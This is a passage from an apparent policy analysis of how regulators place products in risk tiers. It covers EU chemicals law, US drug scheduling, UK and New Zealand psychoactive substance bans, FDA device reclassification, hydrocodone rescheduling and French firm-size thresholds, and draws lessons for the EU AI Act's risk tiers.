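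In 2020, the Commission announced a revision of REACH that would improve registration data and simplify both routes to control. In September 2025, its internal quality board rejected a first draft. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. The Commission plans instead to update technical parts of the law through committees of national experts and to enforce the rules more strictly against imports. These updates are unlikely to fix the main weakness in registration, that ECHA can't reject poor data before a chemical is sold, because it is in the body of the law.

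Industry groups welcomed the decision, including Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body, and its German counterpart, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. Both had raised concerns about global competitiveness. Companies face high energy costs and foreign rivals that ignore EU rules, and they want stable rules before they invest. On this view, complying with REACH is already demanding, and the best improvement would be to catch the firms that don't comply.

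Environmental groups see the same years as a failure to protect people. Hermann and colleagues accuse companies of holding back information while ECHA's committees are working, then sending it to the Commission to delay the decision. The Commission does cite late information from industry as one reason for its delays. Campaigners also count 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, compared with 14 with civil society.

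Neither side has measured how often REACH reaches the wrong decision. Delay is clear evidence of under-protection when ECHA's committees have recommended a control and the Commission hasn't acted. It is weaker evidence at earlier stages, when officials may be right to wait for data. Industry's complaint about cost could be true even if every restriction were justified. The number of meetings measures access, not influence.

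### Claims to test on AI tiers

REACH suggests three claims about AI tiers, each of which evidence could refute.

Companies that can sell before anyone checks their data will submit poor data. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product, and a provider that uses the exemption filter keeps its reasoning on file until an authority asks for it. If the claim about poor data holds, authorities that sample these files will find serious gaps more often than in files that an outside body reviewed before sale. Requiring a regulator to approve every exemption could create a queue like the one for chromium(VI) permits. Checking a random sample and withdrawing products with inadequate files might avoid both the poor data and the queue.

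Listing chemicals by family prevents regrettable substitution, but regulators take longer to agree on it. The AI Act already lists families in one sense, because "systems that filter job applications" covers every vendor and every underlying model. It leaves gaps between neighbouring uses, though. For example, it bans companies from inferring applicants' emotions from their faces, but not from their cover letters. If vendors move from video to text and applicants suffer similar harm, the ban will have had the same result as the limit on BPA in receipts. If text analysis turns out to be much less intrusive, the substitution will have been a success.

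A list that warns of suspected hazards can reduce harm before binding rules take effect. Suppose a use causes €10 million of harm a year, binding rules take nine years and three months, and a warning list takes six months. If the warning reduces harm by only 20%, it prevents €17.5 million of harm before the rules arrive. The AI Act has no such stage for uses that officials suspect but haven't yet classed as high-risk. A candidate list could require the provider of an AI companion for teenagers, for example, to tell customers about the suspected hazard and report incidents. The argument fails if customers ignore the warning, or if officials treat the list as a substitute for acting, as happened with parts of the restrictions roadmap.

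The comparison with chemicals is limited because providers keep updating their AI systems, whereas a molecule doesn't change after ECHA lists it. A list of named AI products would therefore go out of date quickly, keeping some that had become safer and missing others that had become riskier. A listed use would also need a review date and a procedure for removal, which matter much less for a chemical that causes cancer.

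The hazard of an AI system also depends far more on its use than a chemical's does. ECHA can list a chemical for its intrinsic properties and consider exposure later, but a program that ranks people is harmless when it ranks chess players and can cause serious harm when it ranks job applicants. The nearest equivalent of an intrinsic property in AI is a general capability of the underlying model, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. A list based only on hazard might suit those capabilities, but a list of uses has to consider exposure from the start.

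## Case history: how drugs are scheduled

REACH takes years to restrict a chemical, but the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a new drug in the strictest legal category in little more than a month. It does this under the Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, so there is half a century of evidence on whether the law's tiers match the harm drugs do and whether drugs placed in too high a tier are ever moved to a lower one.

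### Five schedules and two agencies

The Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Examples | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | Heroin, LSD | Approved research only |
| II | High | Yes | Fentanyl, oxycodone | Prescription without refills |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Ketamine, anabolic steroids | Prescription, up to five refills in six months |
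| IV | Lower than III | Yes | Diazepam (Valium) | As for III |
| V | Lower than IV | Yes | Cough syrup with a little codeine | Lightest |

Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use, so the DEA has held that even a mild drug without one has to stay in Schedule I. To move to a less restrictive schedule, a drug needs evidence that it works as a medicine, not just evidence that it is fairly safe.

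In the ordinary procedure, officials weigh eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge, the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether people can use it to make a drug that is already scheduled. The DEA must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific evaluation, which the FDA carries out. If the department recommends against control, the DEA can't schedule the drug by this route. Otherwise the DEA publishes a proposal, takes comments and, if an affected party asks, holds a hearing before an administrative law judge, who makes a recommendation.

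In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on drug scheduling. According to *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a post about the report on the blog Bureaucracy Times, the DEA acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025, and the law required a health department evaluation for only 95 of them. The DEA followed the health department's advice in all 84 of those cases that had reached a final decision. The two agencies therefore rarely clash, but they could still agree on the wrong tier. The FDA has never written down what "potential for abuse" means, and its staff rely on professional judgement. They told the GAO that this causes trouble when a drug doesn't resemble anything already scheduled, as with xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. The FDA took three years to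 send a recommendation on xylazine, and the DEA had not finished its own review by spring 2026.

### Three ways to move faster

Three other tools ask for less evidence than the ordinary procedure.

| Tool | Evidence required | Time to take effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scheduling | All eight factors and a health department evaluation | Often years | Until officials change it |
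| Temporary order | Three factors, on abuse and public health | At least 30 days after notice | Two years, plus one |
| Analogue rule | Similarity to a listed drug, proved in court | At once | One prosecution at a time |
| Class-wide control of fentanyl relatives | Chemical structure | At once in 2018, by temporary order | Permanent since 2025 |

A temporary order is meant for "an imminent hazard to the public safety", as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains, and it always places the substance in Schedule I. In July 2026, for example, the DEA announced that it would issue one for a compound in kratom, a plant that people take as a stimulant and painkiller. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) notes that the order would not cover the plant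 itself if the compound stays below set concentrations.

The expiry date of a temporary listing can push agencies to finish the ordinary procedure. In July 2023, the DEA temporarily scheduled five designer sedatives related to Valium. The health department sent its evaluation on 18 June 2025, five weeks before the two-year order was due to expire. The DEA used the one-year extension and made the listing permanent in March 2026 (DEA, 2026).

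Congress added the analogue rule in 1986 because chemists could alter a listed drug slightly and sell the result legally. A substance counts as Schedule I if its structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, it has or is meant to have a similar effect, and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers tried to avoid the last condition by labelling packets "not for human consumption". No agency has to list the substance first, but each jury must decide whether two molecules are "substantially similar", with chemists testifying on both sides. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew enough about the substance. In Kaplow's terms, the analogue rule is a standard, which takes little work to write but a lot to apply.

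Fentanyl was hard to control with either tool because dealers kept selling new variants of this very strong opioid. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed the whole family in Schedule I, defining it by specified changes to the fentanyl molecule. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports an FDA estimate that the definition might cover almost 24 million chemicals, which no agency could evaluate one at a time. The DEA didn't ask for the first evaluations until April 2019, and the health department began to deliver them in July 2020. Congress repeatedly extended the order, then permanently placed the class in Schedule I in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act. When Congress schedules a drug itself, it doesn't have to weigh the eight factors.

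### Do the tiers match the harm?

Britain puts illegal drugs in class A, B or C, with the longest sentences for class A. The best-known test of a drug law's tiers is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), for which a panel of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria in a one-day workshop. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and damage to families. On each criterion, the experts gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the rest in proportion. They then weighted the criteria by comparing how much the gap between 0 and 100 mattered on each. Harm to users received 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

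| British class in 2010 | Overall harm scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | Heroin 55, crack 54, methamphetamine 33, cocaine 27, methadone 14, ecstasy 9, LSD 7, magic mushrooms 6 | 26 |
| B | Amphetamine 23, cannabis 20, mephedrone 13 | 19 |
| C | GHB 19, benzodiazepines 15, ketamine 15, anabolic steroids 10, buprenorphine 7 | 13 |
| None | Alcohol 72, tobacco 26, butane 11, khat 9 | 30 |

The correlation between harm score and legal class was only 0.04, but that figure depends on the four drugs outside the classes, especially alcohol. Among the 16 illegal drugs the correlation is about 0.4, and the classes' average scores are in the right order. The classes therefore carry some information about harm, but they misplace specific drugs badly. Alcohol, the most harmful drug, is not classified at all, and ecstasy and LSD are in the same class as heroin.

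The panel was small, and Nutt had a stake in the outcome. The government had dismissed him as its chief drugs adviser in 2009 after he criticized its decision to move cannabis up a class, and he then founded the committee that the experts belonged to. The ranking isn't very sensitive to the weights, though, since harm to users would need almost 70% of the weight before crack overtook alcohol. A panel of 40 experts from across Europe later produced nearly the same ranking, although the work used the same method and involved some of the same researchers.

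Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) object more fundamentally, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, that one number can't describe a drug, because the harm it does depends on who takes it, how, and under what laws. Alcohol scores so high for harm to others partly because it is legal and most adults drink it, while some of heroin's harm comes from dirty needles and from crime to pay black-market prices. A legislator choosing a tier needs to know how much harm the stricter controls would avert (B in the formulas from decision theory), but the panel's scores are closer to H. Even if alcohol is the most harmful drug in Britain, banning it could be a mistake, as American prohibition in the 1920s suggests. The panel's study is therefore good evidence that legal class doesn't follow harm, but it gives little guidance on which class each drug belongs in.

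### Marijuana from 1970 to December 2026

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, after a health official advised keeping it there at least until ongoing studies were finished. In 1972, a national commission recommended decriminalizing possession for personal use, but President Nixon rejected the advice. Campaigners petitioned for a lower schedule the same year. The DEA's own judge recommended Schedule II in 1988, but the agency refused and adopted a strict test of accepted medical use to justify its decision. The test required, among other things, well-controlled studies proving that the drug works. A court upheld the refusal in 1994, 22 years after the petition. The DEA turned down further petitions, most recently in 2016.

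The health department had agreed with the 2016 refusal. After President Biden ordered a new review in 2022, the department replaced the DEA's test with a looser one, which asks whether licensed practitioners already use the drug widely under state law and whether some credible science supports at least one use. On that basis it recommended Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the move in May 2024. Kreit (2026) points out in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the Act doesn't define its key terms, so the two departments were disputing what Schedule I means as well as the facts about marijuana.

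The proposal stalled before a hearing could take evidence. In April 2026, the Justice Department bypassed the ordinary procedure by using a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which lets the Attorney General skip the usual findings. It moved FDA-approved marijuana medicines and marijuana sold under a state medical licence to Schedule III, and left all other marijuana in Schedule I. Two identical plants can now be in different tiers because one grower has a medical licence and the other a recreational one. In *Petition for Review* (2026), Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana ask a federal appeals court to examine the order.

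A new hearing on the rest of the drug opened on 29 June. In September, opponents of rescheduling asked the judge to halt the case because the GAO had criticized scheduling procedures, and he paused it. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, notes that the GAO made no finding about cannabis. NORML, which campaigns for legalization, reports in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that the judge refused in October to hear more testimony but allowed new briefs. Both sides had filed theirs by 6 November, according to Angell (2026) in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. The judge had not yet made his recommendation, and the Justice Department must make the final decision after he does. In December 2026, 56 years after Congress passed the Act, most marijuana outside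 state medical programmes is still in the same schedule as heroin.

### Why drugs rise faster than they fall

Most of the fast procedures for scheduling drugs tighten controls. Temporary orders, the analogue rule and the fentanyl class all lead to Schedule I, while moving a drug to a lower schedule normally requires a review of all eight factors and possibly a hearing. The April order is an exception, but the Justice Department had to use a treaty power that Congress wrote to keep drugs under control.

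Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, blames the agencies. He argues that law enforcement officials gradually took over the scientific questions Congress gave to the health department. The DEA's strict test of medical use supports his argument, but the health department's own support for Schedule I in 2016 and the 84 recent decisions in which the DEA followed the department's advice do not. Officials in either department also risk more blame for moving a drug to a less restrictive schedule too soon than for leaving it in one that is too restrictive.

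A drug can move to a lower schedule quickly when a company backs it. The FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, in June 2018. The DEA put it in Schedule V three months later and removed it from control in 2020. A 2015 law helps by giving the DEA 90 days to schedule a newly approved medicine. But approval requires trials, and a company has little reason to pay for trials of a plant that anyone can grow. Moving a drug to a stricter schedule through the ordinary process can also be slow when patients and manufacturers defend the drug. A doctor petitioned in 1999 for tighter control of hydrocodone, a common painkiller, but the DEA didn't move the combination pills to a stricter schedule until 2014.

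Placing a drug in the top tier also makes it harder to gather evidence that could justify moving it to a lower one. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), Schedule I status may discourage crime but can make a drug harder to study. Researchers need a special registration and approval for each protocol, and until 2021 one university grew all the marijuana they could legally use. The FDA cleared a trial of smoked marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder in 2011, but the first volunteer didn't take part until 2017, after further federal reviews and a long wait for the marijuana. *The short-term impact of 3 smoked cannabis preparations versus placebo on PTSD symptoms* (Bonn-Miller, Sisley and colleagues, 2021) reported the results for 80 people, and none of the three preparations beat the placebo. Better access to research won't always favor a lower tier, but it is needed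 to find out whether one is justified.

If there is a 20% chance that a drug is in too high a tier, and that mistake costs patients €2 million a year, a study that settles the question is worth up to €4 million over ten years. A public funder should pay for the study if it costs €1 million. If top-tier rules raise the cost to €5 million, the funder should refuse, and the drug will stay in its tier permanently even if it doesn't belong there.

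Recent changes reduce that burden. The HALT Fentanyl Act lets a research institution run studies at several sites under one registration, and the April order protects scientists who get marijuana from a state-licensed seller. The EU AI Act is better on this point because it exempts AI built only for scientific research. A laboratory can therefore study software that infers emotions from faces, but it can't test the software on real job applicants. That would make it hard to collect evidence that the ban is too strict in practice.

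### Banning by effect, and allowing only what is proved safe

By the 2010s, shops in several countries were selling "legal highs", drugs too new to be on any list. Britain and New Zealand responded by reversing the default, so that a new drug was illegal unless the law allowed it.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Possession is legal outside prison. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sale had largely ended and that 332 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who reported using one of these drugs in the previous 12 months fell from 2.6%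 to 1.2% in a year.

The review also found that street dealers had taken over the supply, that homeless people and prisoners were still using the drugs, and that chemists were still inventing new ones. The household survey that showed the fall in use doesn't cover prisons or hostels, so it misses the people at greatest risk. Registered deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales dropped from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018, after the review's data ended. The review had no comparison group, so it can't separate the law's effect from trends already under way, though the closure of the shops is hard to explain without the law.

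A ban that defines drugs by their effect requires proof of that effect. The government's scientific advisers concluded in 2016 that poppers, which widen the blood vessels, act on the brain only indirectly and so fell outside the definition. Two prosecutions over laughing gas collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine and medicines were exempt, but an appeal court later ruled that the exemption didn't cover it. In 2023 Parliament listed laughing gas as a class C drug, which made possessing it an offence. The ban had put the substances it covered in one broad tier, and ministers still wanted to treat some more severely than others.

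New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 banned every new psychoactive product but promised to approve any product whose manufacturer could show that it posed "no more than a low risk" to its users. In the meantime, about 47 products already on the market received interim approval, and the number of outlets fell from several thousand to about 150. Those outlets then drew crowds, local protests and press reports of addiction. In May 2014, Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals in an urgent amendment. The amendment also barred the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, after a public campaign against testing party drugs on animals.

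That amendment closed the route to approval. A manufacturer can't ethically give an untested compound to volunteers without animal data on toxic doses, and the regulator could no longer count such data in the product's favor. Even before the change, officials had expected testing to cost NZ$1–2 million per product, and a company that paid for it would have had trouble keeping competitors from selling something similar. When the health ministry reviewed the law five years on, no product had been approved, so the law had become a complete ban that no one had voted for. Dealers kept selling synthetic cannabis illegally, and a coroner provisionally linked at least 40 deaths to it in the year from June 2017. Some of those people might have died under the old law too, but the default ban didn't remove the hazard.

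### What the tools do to the two errors

An expiry date limits the cost of a false alarm if someone does the research before it arrives. Suppose a regulator lists an AI use on weak evidence, with a 40% chance that it is harmful. Controls cost €1 million a year and avert €4 million a year in harm if the use is harmful. Over ten years, a permanent listing wastes €6 million on average, because there is a 60% chance that the controls achieve nothing. If the listing expires after two years and a study has settled the question by then, the average waste is €1.2 million. If nobody does the study and the listing lapses anyway, the expected loss is €10.8 million, most of it from the 40% chance that the regulator has dropped controls that were needed. An expiry date therefore needs an agency with the duty and the money to do the study.

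Drug law has examples of each outcome. In 1985, the DEA temporarily scheduled several relatives of fentanyl. Two turned out to be essentially inactive, and their control lapsed in 1986. With the 2018 fentanyl order, evaluations started late, so Congress kept renewing a measure that lawmakers were afraid to let expire. Renewal had become the easy choice, and the expiry date no longer tested whether the control was justified.

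Family rules reduce missed hazards by covering variants before anyone sells them, as with the group listing of chemicals. The figure of 24 million possible fentanyl relatives overstates the problem of false alarms, because almost nobody will ever make most of those molecules. False alarms do harm when they restrict a molecule that somebody would have used, such as a potential antidote to overdoses, or when courts convict people over a substance that turns out to be harmless. Research organizations raised the second concern in interviews with the GAO. Family rules also miss drugs outside the family, and dealers have since turned to nitazenes, strong opioids with a different structure. For AI, a family defined by function, such as companions for teenagers, would be harder to escape than one defined by technique, because the provider would have to give up the function.

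In the legal market, default bans deal best with missed hazards, but they also hide false alarms the most. After New Zealand made approval impossible, no company applied, so the regulator had no rejected products to count and no evidence that the rule was too strict. A law that required AI providers to prove low risk before sale could fail in the same way unless it also specified which tests count, how much they may cost and who has to accept the results. New Zealand's interim approvals, which kept a limited number of known products on sale while a regulator watched for injuries, were the part of its scheme most like the capped trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Parliament ended them after ten months, before they had produced enough evidence to show which products were safe.

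## Natural experiments: what happened when products changed tier

New Zealand's Parliament cancelled its interim approvals before anyone could learn much from them. Other regulators have moved products to a new tier and left them there for years, giving researchers time to measure the effects.

When a regulator moves one kind of product to another tier, the product stays the same but the rules for it change, so researchers can study the effect of the rules by comparing the years before and after the move. Comparing different products across tiers doesn't isolate that effect. Pacemakers probably cause more serious injuries than tongue depressors, for example, but they would be more dangerous under any rules. To account for other changes over the same years, researchers subtract whatever happened to similar products that stayed in their tier, a method economists call difference-in-differences.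 Suppose inventors filed 8 patents a year on a device before it moved to a lighter tier and 25 a year afterwards, while patents on comparable devices rose from 8 to 13. The move then accounts for 12 of the 17 extra patents a year. This method can help estimate the cost of controls and the harm they avert, which the formulas from decision theory take as given.

The method can mislead if the regulator moved the product because its risk was already changing. Agencies tend to relax the rules for products that are getting safer and tighten them for products whose harm is growing, and either trend might have continued without the change in tier.

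### Medical devices that moved down a class

The FDA sorts types of medical device into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register. For Class II, a company must usually show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A survey of 204 firms found that this cost an average of $24 million and took ten months. Class III generally requires clinical evidence, and the process cost about $75 million. The FDA puts markedly novel devices in Class III by default because nobody knows their risks yet, and it can move them to a lower class as evidence accumulates.

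In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2025) studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and a larger group moved from Class II to I in 1996 and 1998, including ventilator tubing. He left out moves that manufacturers had petitioned for. Patents on those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, probably because companies petition when they have products ready. The moves the FDA initiated itself had little to do with new technology. Reclassifying contact lenses, for example, took ten years, partly because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential files.

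Rogers compared the devices with three groups: devices with similar earlier figures that never changed class, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved later. Patents on the reclassified devices and the comparison devices followed similar trends for ten years before the moves. The table gives his preferred comparison, with devices matched on their earlier figures. (For prices, he matched medical procedures instead.)

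| Yearly figure per device type | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 before, 3.0 more after | No data, since Class I rarely requires a submission |
| Firms new to the field | 0.07 before, 0.42 more after (FDA submissions) | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after (patents) |
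| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | About 27% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 before, 3.0 more after | 0.14 before, 1.8 fewer than expected after |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 before, 0.9 more after (weak evidence) | 0.21 before, 0.4 fewer than expected after (weak evidence) |

#### From Class III to Class II

The increase in new devices is strong evidence of over-protection. Submissions rose as soon as the new rules took effect, while patents rose gradually, which suggests that some companies already had products that were not worth the cost of Class III approval. Such losses are usually hidden, but the change of class revealed some of them. Submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA procedures and by about 50% among the most experienced.

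The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which reports no increase in severe events. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations for each device type rose from one every four years to about three a year, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparisons show increases of about the same size but are too imprecise to rule out chance. The rise may reflect wider use of the devices, because many more models were on sale. Rogers couldn't check this because he could link only three of the 12 device types to data on medical procedures.

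Even if the move caused all of the harm, it might have been worthwhile. Rogers puts the benefit from innovation at roughly $53 million a year per reclassified device type. If each of the 0.9 extra deaths counts as a loss of $10 million, the total is $9 million a year. The deaths would outweigh the benefit if the FDA's database captured fewer than about one in six of them, even before counting the hospitalisations. The economist Matthew Fiedler questions the benefit figure too, asking in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, his slides on a different draft, whether the calculation properly accounts for research costs.

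Some results have also changed between drafts. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that prices fell by about 35% and the number of new manufacturers rose by 1,000% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version finds no clear change in price and a 600% rise in new firms. Both versions find growth in new products, so that result is safer to rely on.

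#### From Class II to Class I

Removing the Class II review had a smaller effect on innovation. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase isn't statistically significant in the preferred comparison. More new firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports this fall as 32%, but his estimate is in logarithms. The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, rather than a language model, linked devices to procedures.

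Surprisingly, safety seemed to improve. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61–71% lower and deaths 40–70% lower than they would have been otherwise. Reported hospitalisations averaged only 0.14 a year before the moves, so the estimated reduction of 1.8 can't be a fall from that level. Reports grew much less for the devices that moved than for the comparison devices.

Fiedler suspects that the fall in reports reflects a change in the data. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, when many of these moves took place, so the counts before and after came from different reporting systems. Rogers replies that serious reports from other sources also fell, and finds that recalls of the reclassified devices eventually dropped to about half the level of the comparison group. The recall evidence is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the adverse-event database, but the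 recall data start in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the moves.

#### The explanation from liability law

Rogers attributes the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected makers of many Class II devices from injury claims under state law. A device that moved to Class I escaped the review but lost the protection, so its maker had more to lose from an unsafe design. If this explanation is right, large companies should have improved most, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers did find larger reductions in serious events at larger firms, as well as a larger increase in patents that mention safety.

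His other test uses more than 200 device types that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015. Most of them had no protection from lawsuits before the move, so their makers' liability didn't change. Safety didn't change detectably either, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers concludes that liability caused the earlier improvement. But the same result would appear if the earlier improvement was an artefact of the reporting change, because the database had been stable for years by 2015. The Supreme Court also weakened the protection for Class II devices in 1996, and the effect of that ruling is hard to separate from the effect of the moves that year.

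The 2015 result is still useful under either explanation. The FDA stopped reviewing these devices before sale and no measurable harm followed, which suggests the review was over-protective for them. It doesn't suggest the FDA could safely stop reviewing all Class II devices, because the agency had selected low-risk ones. Fiedler makes a similar point about Class III, where the devices that moved differed greatly from those that stayed.

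Rogers also estimates how old a type of device should be before it moves down. Safety tended to improve after a move if the type had been in use for more than about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). This pattern is plausible because engineers learn over time how a device fails. But the estimate for Class II to I is too uncertain to support a precise cut-off. When Rogers measured safety by the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports, he could not distinguish the effect of age from zero.

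### Hydrocodone and the stricter schedule

Evidence on moves to a stricter tier comes from hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller that doctors mostly prescribe in tablets combined with a milder drug, as in Vicodin. In October 2014, the DEA moved these combinations from Schedule III to Schedule II, which ended refills. The rule took effect nationwide on one day, so researchers had no unaffected American patients for comparison. They had to use earlier trends, other drugs or other countries to estimate what would have happened without the change.

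#### Prescriptions

Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016), in a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared the 12 months after the change with the 36 months before it. All three worked for the health department or the FDA, which had recommended the change. Mezher (2016) reports in *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling* that prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell by 22%, but they had already been falling slowly. Lurie told the FDA in an interview that, after adjusting for that trend, the fall was 17% for prescriptions, or 21 million, and 13% for tablets. Refills, which the new rule banned, made up about three quarters of the drop, so it is hard to attribute it to a general change in doctors' habits.

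Doctors replaced about a third of the lost hydrocodone prescriptions with other opioids, leaving a net fall of 14 million opioid prescriptions. *Competitive Effects of Federal and State Opioid Restrictions* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used weekly insurance claims to look for a sudden jump at the date of the change, and found that increases in other opioids, such as oxycodone and tramadol, completely offset the fall in hydrocodone. The studies differ in data and method, so a modest fall in total prescriptions is possible but uncertain.

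Fewer prescriptions could mean that the old schedule was too lax or that the new one is too strict. Walley (2016) points out in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* that the prescribing study doesn't report changes in pain treatment, addiction or overdose. Lurie said that his team had not examined whether the patients who lost prescriptions had needed them.

#### Patients in pain

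Over-protection would be easiest to detect in cancer patients, because many have severe pain and a clear need for opioids. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling* (Shen, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) followed 52,371 older Americans with advanced lung cancer. A year after the rescheduling, the share who visited an emergency department with a diagnosis of cancer pain was 1.2 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. Hospital admissions rose by about the same amount. But the study found no increase on a broader measure that included back, chest and other pain, so doctors may have recorded cancer pain differently without treating more of it.

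*Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found that hydrocodone use among lung cancer patients near the end of life declined steadily throughout the period, with no sudden drop when the rule changed. This makes the rule a less likely cause of the extra emergency visits. For breast cancer patients, however, *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* found a large immediate drop, after which use continued to decline at the earlier rate. The new schedule may therefore have over-protected some cancer patients, but the evidence is too weak to say how many.

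#### Illegal markets

Restricting a legal product can also push people towards a more dangerous one. In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) collected data from 31 illegal online markets between September 2013 and July 2016, using customer reviews as a proxy for sales. They estimated the trend in each drug's share of sales before October 2014 and tested whether it changed after then. They ran the same test on other prescription drugs, such as sedatives and stimulants, and on sellers outside the United States.

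By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers. They would have made up 6.7% if the earlier trend had continued. The share was growing about four percentage points a year faster than before. The researchers found no such change among foreign sellers or for the other prescription drugs. Fentanyl went from the least bought of four common opioids to the second most bought, which is alarming because it is much stronger than hydrocodone.

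The study measured shares, so it can't show how much the total quantity grew. It also covered only 13 months before the change, and the earlier trend was uncertain (2.4 points a year, with a standard error of 4.0). Illegal opioids such as heroin moved the opposite way, with an estimated change of −4.2 points a year, so opioids as a whole didn't clearly gain share. Some buyers may have switched between illegal products instead of arriving from pharmacies. The study is reasonable evidence that people sought substitutes, but it can't establish that the new schedule caused more harm than it prevented. That would require counting overdoses among people who lost legal access and among people the change kept from becoming addicted.

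### French firms that stay below 50 employees

A business can also choose its own tier if the boundary depends on something it controls. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied a period when French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a costly procedure for large layoffs. More than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50, whereas without such a boundary the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases.

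The economists used this bulge, and the shortage of firms just above the line, to estimate how much the duties cost. In their model, more talented managers run larger firms, and some choose to stay at 49 workers because growing would cost more than it earned. They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. The bulge is observed, but the losses depend on the model and don't include any benefits of the duties, such as fewer accidents at work.

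Some of the bulge may also come from firms reporting fewer employees than they had. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, two researchers at France's statistics office, found in 2010 that the bulge was much smaller in payroll records than in tax returns.

The French evidence supports the theory that sharp steps in duties distort behaviour. Firms that would have grown safely stay small, which is an effect of over-protection. Workers are under-protected when their firm stays at 49 employees, or reports 49 while employing 55, because they go without a safety committee even if their work is as dangerous as the work at a larger firm. The study doesn't show whether 50 employees is the right threshold, because it measured how firms responded to the duties, not how many accidents the duties prevent.

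### How far the results carry to AI

The high-risk duties of the EU AI Act don't apply until December 2027, so these older cases are the best available guide to their effects. They suggest that a high tier will discourage small and inexperienced companies most. The duties should affect hiring tools less than Class III affects devices, because the provider assesses its own product and doesn't have to run clinical trials costing tens of millions of dollars. But a small software company may have much less revenue to cover the cost of compliance.

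The safety results transfer less well. If liability did improve the devices, it worked because an injured patient knows about the injury, can often trace it to a product, and can sue. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a program ranked them low, let alone why. If the EU moved ranking tools to a lower tier and relied on lawsuits instead, their makers would probably have less incentive to avoid discrimination than device makers have to avoid injuries. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to buy liability insurance so that insurers monitor them, but that also works only if victims can bring claims.

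An AI tool's age is a poor guide to when it should move to a lower risk tier, because providers update their tools so often that an earlier record may not describe the current version. A regulator would do better to ask how much testing the current version has had and whether it fails in similar ways to earlier versions.

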